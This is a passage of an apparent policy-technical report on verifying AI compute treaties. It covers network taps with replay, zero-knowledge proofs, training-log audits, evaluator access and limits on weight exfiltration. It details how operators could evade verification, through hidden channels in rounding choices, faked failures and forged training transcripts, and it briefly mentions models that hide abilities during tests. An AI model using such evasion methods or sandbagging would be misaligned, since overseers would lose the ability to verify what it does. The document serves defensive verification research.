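After Chaudhuri and colleagues reported their findings, Nvidia replied that customers should disable telemetry for sensitive uses, such as Multi-Instance GPU and confidential computing. Confidential computing encrypts a customer's data and isolates the work so that even the cloud provider can't read it. Nvidia says the H100 disables all its performance counters in this mode "to prevent their use in side-channel attacks".

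This advice conflicts with verification by telemetry. The customers with the most to lose would switch off the readings a verifier relies on, and anyone hiding a training run could use the same mode and give the same reason. A current probe would still work, because disabling the counters does not change the current in the cable. But it would reopen the side channel the customer was trying to close, with a finer signal than the counters provided.

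Running the classifier inside the protected environment would be better, because only the signed answer would leave it. The customer would have to trust the classifier's code, which both sides could examine beforehand, and the verifier would have to trust the hardware that signs the answer.

Until such chips exist, a treaty could let each operator keep a limited number of chips without telemetry. At the speeds in the earlier example, 3,000 chips could not reach a cap of 10^26 FLOP within a year even at full utilisation. The verifier would need to know only the number of these chips and that no fast links connect them to other clusters.

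## Network taps and re-running recorded work

Power meters and chip sensors give indirect evidence of what a site's chips are doing. A network tap gives more direct evidence because it records the prompts that reach the chips and the answers that leave them. A second machine can then run the same model on a sample of the recorded prompts and check whether it gets the same answers. If the answers match, the operator described that work truthfully.

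The recording contains customers' documents, and replaying it requires the model's weights and code. How much of this the verifier sees depends mainly on who controls the replay machine.

### From the cable to the comparison

Engineers can place taps at the edge of a data centre or on the cables inside it. Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that either kind can be added to existing sites. A tap at the edge records mostly prompts and answers. A tap between chips would also record the weight updates exchanged during training, but the volume of data is far larger.

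With a tap at the edge, a check would work like this:

1. The operator arranges a group of chips, such as a rack or a whole site, so that every link to the outside passes through the tap.
2. The tap computes a hash of each bundle of traffic. A hash is a kind of cryptographic commitment: a short string, typically 256 bits, that anyone with the same data can recompute.
3. The tap sends the verifier only the hashes. The operator stores the traffic itself.
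4. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random.
5. The operator loads the matching data into the replay machine, which confirms that they produce those hashes, re-runs the work and compares the results.

The hashes commit the operator to its records before it knows which ones the verifier will pick, so it cannot invent a harmless version afterwards.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a network tap for cases where each side may suspect the other of tampering with it. The verifier supplies the processor that computes the hashes. A fibre splitter, which divides a beam of light and does no computing, gives the prover a copy of everything that processor sends out. The prover recomputes the hashes, so it would notice any extra data. A device belonging to the prover then forwards the hashes on its own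 schedule to prevent the verifier's processor from signalling through their timing. The verifier checks that device with another splitter.

The operator could also cheat by hiding the results of secret work in outgoing traffic. Some fields in network packets can hold arbitrary values, so the tap overwrites them with random numbers that the two sides generate together. This makes the results hard to get out, provided that guards and inspections rule out hidden radios and other unmonitored links, but it does not stop the chips from doing secret work.

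### Why a small replay machine is enough

The sampling works in the same way as checking chip serial numbers. If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier replays k of them, then:

chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. This probability does not depend on the total number of records, so 3,200 checks are enough whether a site serves a million or a billion requests a day.

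Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, works out the cost for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and requests that average 6,000 tokens:

2 × 10^11 parameters × 3,200 requests × 6,000 tokens ≈ 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP

An H100 at 40% utilisation performs that many operations in under three hours, although holding the model would take several chips. A service that processes 2 trillion tokens a day does about 100,000 times as much work.

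Even 0.1% of a billion requests is a million requests, so it helps to estimate how many false records an operator could expect to pass off before the verifier finds one. If the machine replays one record in every 1,000, that number is about 1,000. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much forbidden work fits into each record.

### Getting exactly the same answer

Re-running honest work does not always give identical results, because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the rounding. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. AI chips add millions of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the hardware and software, and a tiny difference can occasionally change the next token a model generates.

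A replay that tolerates these differences leaves room for hidden messages, because the operator can choose between answers that would both pass. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could hide about 0.1 bits per token this way. In the worst case, where the operator controls every answer, a site with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 megabits a second. That is enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. An operator who instead faked chip failures, and encoded information in when answers broke off, could send only about a kilobit a day without exceeding the normal failure rate.

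Exact replay would close most of this gap. Cankaya found that ordinary inference software gives the same result down to the last bit under the same conditions, except for a few models whose software lets parallel additions finish in a random order. Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips. In one test it matched all 71 million numbers compared. A verifier could therefore replay work without buying or trusting the prover's type of chip, though slowly. The 3,200 checks would keep about 3 server processors busy all day without imitating the chips, and at least ten times as many with it.

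To reproduce a result exactly, the replay machine needs five things:

- the chip model
- the exact weights
- how the operator divided the model among its chips
- the software versions and any custom code for the chips
- the batch size (how many requests the chips processed together) at each step

Exact replay leaves less room for cheating, but it puts more of the developer's engineering into the replay machine, including secrets such as custom chip code and batch sizes. The code is part of what gives the developer high utilisation, and the batch sizes show how efficiently it serves its customers.

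The program doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which most frontier developers use, although Cankaya found that several of these models also give repeatable results. Training is harder to replay because its backward pass more often adds numbers in a random order. Developers can avoid this, and some already do because repeatable runs are easier to debug.

### If the verifier runs the replay

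A verifier that controls the machine knows which program the machine runs. It can check the weights and code against an approved list, which would show whether the sampled work followed the inference-only rule and the tested-model rule. Without such a list, someone has to decide from the code whether the program is training a model.

The verifier's machine then holds the weights, the code and customers' text. The 3,200 requests in the example contain about 19 million tokens. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, by Lucid Computing, a startup that develops verification methods, calls this exposure the most critical difficulty with replay, because developers and auditors would have to agree on a security regime they both trust.

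A strict limit on outgoing data can keep a model's weights from leaking, but it does little to protect short secrets. At one kilobit per second, a trillion-parameter model stored as 8-bit numbers would take about 250 years to leak, while a training method described in 2,000 characters would take 16 seconds. A customer's password or merger plan could leak just as quickly.

The two sides could instead put the replay machines in a guarded room at the prover's site. Each would supply its own equipment, and the prover would see every message before it left the room. If the only messages are "match" and "no match", the intended exposure is close to zero. The verifier's equipment would still handle the secrets, so the prover would have to rule out hidden transmitters and signals in the power supply. Ruling these out is more realistic for a few racks than for a whole data centre.

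### If the prover runs the replay

The prover can also keep the replay machine under its own control. The verifier then receives hashes of the machine's inputs and outputs, and compares the output hashes with those from the original tap. This only works if the replay is exact, because a difference of one bit produces a completely different hash.

The verifier never sees prompts, code or weights. It may see the size and timing of each bundle of traffic, which would show how busy the service is. It may also see the size of the weight file, which indicates the number of parameters. The operator could hide much of this by padding files and hashing traffic in large bundles at fixed intervals. Large bundles also stop the verifier from identifying a short message by hashing guesses and looking for a match.

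However, a matching replay proves only that some program produced the recorded output from the recorded input. A training run can pass that test as easily as a chatbot can. Since the verifier cannot read the program, the treaty has to define permitted work by properties visible from outside.

Reuter and colleagues (2026) propose such a property in *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*. Work is compartmentalised if the operator can divide it into separate pieces, each with a small input, a small output and a limited amount of computing in between. The operator commits to one frozen copy of the weights and inference code, and each piece's output must be reproducible from that copy and the piece's own small input.

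Inference fits this description, since even a prompt of a million tokens takes up only about 2 megabytes. A training run on a trillion tokens does not, because its final weights depend on all the training data, which is a million times as large as that prompt. Splitting the run into small steps, each with no more data than a prompt, would not solve the problem, because every step starts from the weights that the previous one produced, and the frozen copy does not contain them. Those weights would have to count as input, along with the other numbers the training procedure keeps. For a very large model, these come to 10 to 20 terabytes, up to ten million times the size of the prompt.

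Reuter and colleagues argue that no frontier training run could pass their checks, even with an algorithm designed to pass them. The gap of six or seven orders of magnitude is wide enough to allow for compression and other tricks. The rule is likely to be weaker against small changes to an existing model. The weights that LoRA training adds may take up only tens of megabytes, much closer to the size of a long prompt. The treaty would also have to limit how often an operator could replace the frozen copy, since each replacement could bring in the results of more training.

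### Proof without a replay machine

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for anyone to re-run the work. The method that proves a compute total is below a cap can, in principle, prove that a whole calculation was done correctly. The prover translates the model's arithmetic into a long list of equations and proves that it knows numbers that satisfy all of them, without revealing the numbers. The verifier learns that a model matching the committed weights produced the output.

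Standard systems hide the weights but reveal the architecture, because the number of layers and attention heads determines the equations. They expose more about the architecture than a replay that the prover runs itself. Some methods for image-recognition networks also hide the architecture.

The main obstacle is the computing time that proofs require. In one test on very small models, proving that a single token came from the committed model took more than a million times as long as producing it. The test reproduced the chip's exact rounding, which is unusually slow to prove, and a version with whole-number arithmetic was about ten times faster. Proofs of longer passages add less time relative to running the model. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a system called zkLLM can prove a 2,048-token pass through a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes on one Nvidia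 A100. The same chip would need roughly 0.4 seconds for the pass itself, so the proof takes up to about 2,000 times as long.

Sampling makes even a large overhead seem manageable. One hundred A100s could produce at least 9,600 of these proofs a day. If all of them succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that no more than about 0.03% of the records were false. At a million-fold overhead, an operator that spent 0.1% of its computing on proofs could still prove one token in every billion. It could then expect to produce about a billion false tokens before one was caught, enough to carry a few gigabytes of hidden data.

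One reply to this argument is that a proof about one token must also cover all the text before it, so 10,000 tokens of context could make each proof take 10,000 times as much computation. The operator could avoid this by also committing to the intermediate results that a model stores for each token, so that every step has its own proof. But the operator could then use a false step to smuggle out those stored results, about 30 kilobytes for a large model, instead of a single token. A billion false steps would carry 30 terabytes, enough to send out a trillion-parameter model about thirty times. This greatly weakens the argument for a rule meant to keep secretly trained models from leaving. It weakens the argument less for a ban on training across many racks, since an ordinary run exchanges updates of that size thousands of times.

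Mistakes in the equations are another risk. If programmers leave out a condition, a prover can produce a valid proof of a false statement, and such errors have a long history.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) challenges the common judgement that zero-knowledge proofs of training are impractical at frontier scale. Published results are still far from that scale. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* estimates that, for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving a fine-tuning step takes about 1,000 times as much computation as the step itself.

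### Limiting traffic without replaying it

Lucid proposes avoiding replay. The operator would divide its chips into pods of about one rack each. A device on each pod's outside link would limit traffic to one gigabit per second, or about 14 megabits per second per chip. A router would send each request to a random pod, so that pods could not easily pass training data to one another. The design builds on Scher and Thiergart's idea of slow links between groups of chips.

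The verifier would need to know only the wiring and the volume of traffic. Lucid Computing estimates that the limits would multiply the chip-hours needed to train a model ten times the size of today's largest by at least 350. A limit of ten gigabits would cut the multiple to 35. The protection is weaker against smaller models and new training methods. Developers would also have to move web searches and other tools out of the pods.

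### Pilots and tests

In 2026 engineers began to build parts of these systems. Amodo is assembling a pilot that combines network taps with replay on one rack of Nvidia H200s. It uses DiFR, a method that checks inference while allowing for small rounding differences. Because of that allowance, the pilot will not by itself close the hidden channel in the answers. Lucid runs a testbed on racks of H100s in a research cluster. According to Amodo, a government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. Lucid has not yet built its traffic limits, but plans to test them on a similar testbed.

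More than 100 researchers and engineers discussed these methods on 17 May 2026 at the AViD workshop, which FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety hosted. Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a replay prototype that handles rounding differences, and Bing-Jyue Chen described rapid progress on zero-knowledge proofs. The organisers' summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), says current methods can feasibly prove which version of a model is running. Such a proof would cover the tested-model rule, and companies have their own reasons to want one, such as detecting tampering by insiders. The summary also says many of the approaches are not ready for use at scale.

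*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* applies a stricter standard to the inference-only rule. It says that no prototype has yet reached the thresholds at which its author would expect inference checks to slow training substantially.

About 40 people at another workshop, in Berkeley, largely agreed on a basic design with declared work, devices outside the chips and a replay cluster with limited outgoing data. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, a participant's account, describes the community working on treaty verification in mainland China as essentially nonexistent. Both governments would have to examine the equipment before either could rely on it, so the lack of Chinese researchers could delay a treaty as much as the engineering does.

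### Several places in the ranking

Replay has no single place in a ranking by exposure, because the same tap can feed very different checks.

| Form of the check | What the verifier can learn |
|---|---|
| Traffic limit, no replay | Wiring and volume of traffic |
| Replay by the prover | Hashes, with some signs of demand and model size |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Usually the architecture, but not the weights |
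| Replay in a jointly guarded room | "Match" or "no match", plus anything that leaks from the verifier's equipment |
| Replay by the verifier | Code, weights and customers' text in the sample |

Replay run by the prover exposes about as much sensitive information as a sealed power meter, while replay run by the verifier comes closer to handing over the model. A treaty that required "network taps and replay" without saying who runs the replay would leave most of the exposure undecided.

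## Code review and training-log audits

Some rules would limit how a developer trains a model as well as how much compute the developer uses. For example, a treaty might ban training data that contains code for hacking. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) suggests that models trained with more than a set amount of reinforcement learning in writing code must not exceed a set score on certain tests. Electricity readings can't show whether a developer followed rules like these, so a verifier would want to see the developer's own files.

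### What the files contain

| File | Rule it helps to check | Secrets it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration file | Compute cap | Architecture, batch size, learning rates |
| Training code | Inference-only rule, bans on particular methods | Parallelism, custom kernels |
| Data manifest | Limits on training data | Data mixture, suppliers, possible copyright liability |
| Loss curve | Compute cap, if a run continues an earlier one | Efficiency, instabilities |
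| Experiment notes | Bans on developing particular methods | Which ideas failed |

A configuration file contains the settings for a run, including the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the weights. Suppose the model uses 200 billion parameters per token and trains for a million steps, on batches of 40 million tokens. It processes 40 trillion tokens, so the standard formula gives:

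6 × (2 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The total compute is below a cap of 10^26 operations, but the verifier has also learned the model's size, its batch size and its ratio of data to parameters. Developers choose these values after many smaller runs, and a rival that copied them could skip much of that testing. The learning rate is just as valuable to a rival, and the verifier doesn't need it to calculate compute.

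Training code determines how the chips divide the work (parallelism). It may also include custom kernels, small programs that make one kind of calculation run faster on a particular chip. A verifier might read the code to confirm that a program described as inference never adjusts the weights. A rival who saw the same code could use it to improve its own utilisation, the share of its chips' maximum computing speed that it actually uses. Raising utilisation from 35% to 45% would let the rival finish the same training run in 22% less time.

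A data manifest lists the mixture of training data and often names the suppliers. To enforce a ban on hacking code in that data, the verifier only needs to know whether the data contains any. A rival could learn from the full manifest which companies to buy from. In Patel and Han's small-scale experiments, newer data saved more compute than newer training methods did, so the manifest may be more useful to a rival than the training code. Disclosing the manifest could also expose the developer to copyright claims.

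A loss curve records how well the model predicts text as training proceeds. An untrained model that chooses among 200,000 tokens starts with a loss of about 12, the natural logarithm of 200,000. If the curve starts at 2, the run continued from a trained model, and the compute used for that model should probably count towards the cap. Anyone who knows the compute per step can also use the curve to work out the developer's efficiency throughout the run. Sudden jumps in the loss reveal instabilities, and the restarts that follow may show how the engineers fixed them.

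Experiment notes describe the trials researchers do on small models before a large training run. An auditor could learn from them that a developer was working on a banned method. The notes also record failures, which developers seldom publish. Suppose 36 of 40 ideas failed, and each trial occupied 500 chips for a week. A rival that read the notes could avoid about 3 million chip-hours of trials, slightly more than DeepSeek reported using to train V3.

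### What one page can give away

All these files are small compared with a model's weights, and the most valuable part may be a single line. For example, one log page might summarise six trial runs of 10^21 FLOP each.

| Run | Change from the standard design | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 2.311 |
| 2 | None (repeat) | 2.309 |
| 3 | Fewer but wider layers | 2.311 |
| 4 | Twice as many experts, each half the size | 2.268 |
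| 5 | Larger batches | 2.334 |
| 6 | Shorter documents first | 2.308 |

The two standard runs differ by 0.002, so the results of runs 3 and 6 are probably noise. Larger batches made the model worse. Run 4's loss was 0.042 below the standard runs' average of 2.310. If ten times as much compute normally lowers the loss by 0.14 at this scale, the new design lowers it about as much as doubling the compute would (10^0.3 ≈ 2).

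A rival may already have read about all four changes in published papers without knowing which one would help. If it thought exactly one would, and considered each equally likely, it learns only two bits of information from the page. But those two bits could let it train an equally good model with half the compute, if the gain holds at larger scale.

Code and log reviews rank high for exposure because an inspector could remember a result without writing anything down, and an engineer back home could use it the same week. Searching bags and blocking radio signals can't prevent this.

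Checking the compute cap does not require this disclosure, because a verifier could add up the compute of the six runs without seeing the changes or the losses.

### Showing less of the files

A developer could redact its configuration file, leaving only the numbers needed to calculate compute. The verifier would still learn the size of the model and the dataset, unless the developer gave only the compute total. The verifier might also miss a redacted line that loads another model's weights at the start of the run.

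The developer could hash each line of the file before the run to rule out later changes. It would first need to add a random string to each line, because otherwise anyone could find the batch size by hashing every plausible value. The hashes would show whether the file had changed, but they wouldn't prove that the chips used it.

A developer can keep its training logs closed until the verifier picks a few pages at random to open. Suppose a log has 1,000 pages, of which the developer has falsified 10, and 30 others contain a valuable result. If the verifier opens 20 pages, it has an 18% chance of finding a false one and a 46% chance of seeing at least one valuable result. Opening more pages would increase both chances. Sampling gives little protection to facts that appear on every page, such as the architecture, and it can't detect a run that the developer never logged.

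In an automated query, a program on a sealed machine reads the files, so no person has to see them. The program answers a fixed list of questions, such as "Did any run exceed 10^26 FLOP?" Each yes-or-no answer exposes at most one bit beyond compliance, but the answers can add up. If the verifier could choose each question after seeing the previous answer, it could find one value among a million with 20 questions. Both sides should therefore agree on the questions in advance.

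Fixed questions are easier to evade, because a developer that knows how the program searches for hacking code can disguise the code before training on it. Shavit suggests that verifiers keep some of their tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with some of its methods. The developer would then have to run an unexamined program on its most sensitive files. This is reasonable only if the machine can output nothing except "pass" or "fail", and even then a badly chosen test could expose a secret.

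### Proving how a model was trained

All these methods depend on the files being genuine. Shavit proposed a way to link a developer's records to the chips that did the training:

1. At random times, each chip's built-in software saves a snapshot of the part of the model in its memory and records a hash of it.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every run, containing the settings, the data in order and a series of checkpoints (copies of the weights saved along the way). It gives the verifier only hashes of the transcript.
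3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips for tampering and collect the snapshot hashes.
4. The developer loads the matching transcripts onto a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection.
5. The cluster repeats a few short segments of the training. It starts from one checkpoint and compares its result, W′, with the next checkpoint in the transcript, W.
6. If the difference is small enough (‖W − W′‖ < ε), the segment passes. Other programs on the cluster then check the transcript against the treaty's rules.

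The number of inspections is manageable for large runs. Shavit considers a limit of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP and a world with 10 million H100s. A run of that size would occupy about 49,000 chips, or 0.49% of the total, for 30 days. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of those chips will have at least one after 30 days. Each inspection then has about a 0.47% chance of finding evidence, so about 490 inspections a month would give a 90% chance of catching the run. That is about 6,000 inspections a year, and Shavit assumes one inspector could do at least 1,000 of them.

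More chips, or faster ones, would require more inspections. The guarantee also covers only runs at least twice the limit, because a snapshot from the first half of such a run does not prove a violation.

Outside the trusted cluster, the verifier sees serial numbers, hashes and the results of the checks. It also learns something about the number and timing of runs. This includes small runs, because the verifier can't tell whether a snapshot came from a small run or a large one until it has a matching transcript. The cluster holds the developer's data, settings and weights, so a leak from it would be as serious as one from a replay machine.

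The main weakness is that a developer might invent a transcript that passes the audit. For example, it could claim that a snapshot of trained weights shows the model's random starting weights. Requiring all developers to generate starting weights from a short random seed would prevent this and make it harder to present one long run as several short ones.

Shavit's method builds on proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues designed in 2021 to settle disputes over who had trained a model. Other researchers soon found ways to defeat it. A treaty needs a stronger method, because a cheater knows the real training history and may be willing to use more compute to fake the training record than the original run required.

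Shavit also suggests having developers commit to their settings and data before a run begins, so that they can't later invent a false history to fit a snapshot. But it is unclear how to do this for reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its training data during the run. Developers rely on reinforcement learning far more now than they did in 2023, so this gap has become more important.

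In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud added a test that relies on models predicting text unusually well just after training on it. Their methods caught all known attacks on proof-of-learning. However, in 2025 Baker and colleagues still listed detecting code and data designed to fool partial re-runs as an open research problem. Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for a shared cluster, but they remain far too slow for training at frontier scale.

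### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

The closest precedents for this kind of access are recent arrangements between American developers and independent evaluators. In September 2026 Amodei promised that embedded evaluators would help assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models (quoted in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access.

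The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) reports that they can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require redactions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

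In its first large assessment under close access, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the work, holding about fifteen interviews and studying internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The assessment is only a partial precedent because METR studied the pace of research and did not audit training code.

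METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusion, that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it said the redactions protected information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

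Gyges argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be a meaningful check, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. This public disagreement with Anthropic is some evidence of METR's independence, but it doesn't answer Gyges's point about authority.

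According to its account of external testing, OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside teams used their own methods to assess risks such as deception, hacking and help with laboratory work. Such tests can examine a model's behaviour without exposing its training code, so they are a weaker precedent for code review than METR's access to Anthropic.

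### Why a rival state might not get the same access

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and agreed on terms with them. They could sue an American evaluator for breaking a confidentiality agreement, and METR does not train frontier models that would benefit from a stolen method. An inspector from a rival state might pass the method to a competitor at home, where American courts could do little.

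Redaction helps much less when the verifier is a rival. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information as examples of material too commercially sensitive to publish. The company lets METR see sensitive evidence so that METR can publish its conclusions. A rival government would have to trust those conclusions or ask to see the evidence.

On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about METR's redacted report. White (2026) replied for the company on 4 December and refused to provide the unredacted version or the missing information, but accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) asked the same day for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the material but does not rule out showing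 it to the committee in private.

The committee only requested this evidence, whereas a treaty could legally require its disclosure. But if Anthropic is reluctant to show it to a committee in an allied country, it would probably resist showing it to Chinese inspectors even more.

Access to finished models is less sensitive, but it has also caused friction. In September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British safety institute. In its answer to a written parliamentary question, *USA* (Reed and Elmore, 2026), the government said that the institute has a strong relationship with Anthropic and continues to test the world's most capable models before deployment.

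Each additional organisation that holds sensitive information gives thieves another target. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March and probed its systems in May, trying but failing to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An agency that held the training records of every frontier developer would be a far more attractive target, particularly for intelligence services.

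A treaty could let each country's own evaluators read the files and send the other side only agreed answers. This would keep the code and logs within each country, but the United States and China would each have to trust the other's evaluators. Shavit's shared cluster is meant to avoid that dependence, but it requires putting the files on a machine that both governments can trust.

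## Access to model weights

The weights are the model itself, so a rival that received a copy of them could start using the model the same day. Training code and logs describe how a developer made the model. Verifiers can check most rules with far less access than a copy of the weights would give them.

### What a copy gives its holder

Anyone who holds a model's weights gets its full capability without paying to train it. In the earlier example, a training run of 10^26 FLOP occupied 100,000 chips for 29 days. A trillion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per parameter takes up one terabyte, which fits in the memory of 16 H100s.

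Someone who holds the weights can also remove the safeguards. Some safeguards are separate programs that screen requests and answers on the developer's servers, and a thief would not run them. Others come from training the model to refuse, which further training can undo. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* gives the loss of safeguards as a reason for guarding weights.

The weight file also reveals most of the architecture. It consists of large tables of numbers, and their count and dimensions show how many layers the model has, how wide they are and how many experts each layer contains.

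The weights don't directly reveal the training recipe or the data. The file contains the model's final parameter values, but not the learning rates, the order of the data or the experiments that failed. DeepSeek published V3's weights, but outsiders still did not learn which sources its data came from. Someone who has the weights can get some clues about the data, because models memorise passages of their training text and may repeat them when prompted. But a thief who wanted to build a better model would still have to work out how to train one.

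### Grades of access

| Access | A rule that needs it | What the verifier can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint of the weights | The deployed model is the one that was tested | How many versions exist and when they changed |
| Fixed test questions | No deployed model may exceed a set score on a test of weapons knowledge | Ability in the tested fields |
| Free querying | The model must refuse to help with weapons, even when users try to trick it | Ability in any field, and text that could train another model |
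| Internal probabilities or activations | A limit on perplexity, or a ban on models that hide abilities during tests | The model's width and possibly some of its weights |
| Supervised use at the prover's site | A limit on what the model can do once someone removes its safeguards | Ability without safeguards, and much of the architecture |
| A copy | A duty to share the model with other states | Everything in the weights, permanently |

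Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule that developers must test whether a model makes weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain before they deploy it widely. Fixed questions suit rules like this. An exact score would show a rival how good an unreleased model is in that field, so a sealed machine could grade the answers and report only "pass" or "fail".

To check a rule about what a determined user could extract from a model, the verifier has to try tricks that the developer did not expect, so a fixed list of tests is too narrow. To find out what a thief could do with the model, the verifier has to remove its safeguards through further training. The verifier's staff could do this on the prover's machines and leave with only the results.

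Scher and Thiergart suggest running such tests in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and keeps each side's data from the other. They warn that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. Harack and colleagues would instead build a data centre that both sides have verified. They think this kind of verification could be possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort.

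None of these tests requires the verifier to take away a copy of the weights. A treaty on sharing the benefits of AI might require that, but the purpose of such a rule would be to disclose the weights.

### Rules that need only a fingerprint

A fingerprint is a hash of the weight file. If the tested and deployed files have the same hash, they contain the same weights. The verifier can also check the hash against a list of approved models. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya) lists approval before deployment as an example rule. A fingerprint would be enough to check compliance with that rule, or with a promise to leave a model unchanged between reviews.

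A hash reveals nothing about secret weights, because nobody can guess a terabyte of numbers and check the guess. But anyone can hash public weights, so a hash could reveal that a defence ministry runs a particular public model. The ministry could prevent this by adding a secret random string to the file before hashing it.

Fingerprints are inconvenient because any change to the weights produces a new one. A developer that serves the same model in 8-bit and 4-bit versions would have to register both, or show on a replay machine that it made one from the other. The fingerprint also doesn't cover the instructions and tools around the model, which can make the same weights more capable. The verifier still needs evidence, such as a replay, that the chips are running the registered file.

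### Why size protects weights

The 250 years that a trillion-parameter model would need to leak through a link of one kilobit per second come from a simple division:

time to leak = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ link speed

10^12 × 8 ÷ 1,000 = 8 × 10^9 seconds, or about 250 years

A page of 3,000 characters, at 8 bits each, contains 24,000 bits and takes 24 seconds. Twenty pages of notes and code take eight minutes.

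| Link speed | A terabyte of weights | One page |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kilobit per second | 250 years | 24 seconds |
| 5 kilobits per second | 51 years | 5 seconds |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 0.02 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | Almost instant |

No practical limit on the data rate would protect algorithmic secrets in the same way. To keep one page from leaking for a year, the limit would have to be less than a thousandth of a bit per second, which is too slow to report test results. Cankaya and colleagues think that trying to stop every bit from leaking is probably futile.

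Compression would shorten this time. Researchers have shrunk weights sixteenfold with little loss of capability after some further training, which would cut 250 years to about 16. A hundredfold reduction may be feasible and would cut it to two and a half years. The parties should therefore base the limit on the smallest useful version of the model.

A busy commercial service can't work at these speeds. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate that 72 chips answering text requests need about 1.4 megabytes per second. At that rate, sending out a terabyte would take about eight days, or 12 minutes from a site with 1,000 such groups if an attacker controlled all the outgoing traffic. The slowest links therefore suit a test room, where the verifier needs only a few results. The risk of theft through the public service exists with or without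 a treaty.

### Limits in use and their cost

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun limiting the flow of data out of the systems that hold its weights. The controls can block unusual traffic. Anthropic called them preliminary and expected the limits to eventually be low enough that a thief would struggle to remove the weights before someone noticed. Its wider security measures were aimed mainly at non-state attackers.

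*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter design, meant to withstand attacks by the best-equipped states. Weights would stay in isolated enclaves, with hardware that caps outgoing data even if every other defence fails. To save capacity, the developer would delete the model's reasoning before sending out its answers. Each enclave would occupy a single site, and anything too large for its data link would travel on encrypted drives, which could make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. The document is a draft and aims to make this level of security achievable by 2028 or 2029.

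Text compresses much better than weights do, so compressing answers allows a lower cap. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) suggests going further by having the most capable models send only short answers to a weaker model's questions. The weaker model would then write the full reply to the user.

Attackers could also bypass the official link with radio signals, sound or fluctuations in the power supply. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) estimates that metal enclosures, filters, jammers and sensors could keep such leaks to a few kilobits per second. For eight racks worth about $32 million, the equipment would cost $35,000 to $150,000, or 0.1% to 0.5% of the racks' value. Guards and inspections would cost extra, and taking apart a sample of ten racks could destroy tens of millions of dollars of hardware. The estimate comes from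 three weeks of research, and nobody has built the design.

MIRI's scenario also involves a prover who is smuggling out evidence of forbidden work and loses if caught once. A developer guarding secrets from a verifier is in a weaker position, because catching a thief doesn't recover what was already stolen. The developer would at least have time to notice the theft of weights, since sending out a terabyte at five kilobits per second would take 51 years.

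These limits don't stop a person from carrying the weights out on a storage device. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte, so the developer would still need to search people and encrypt disks.

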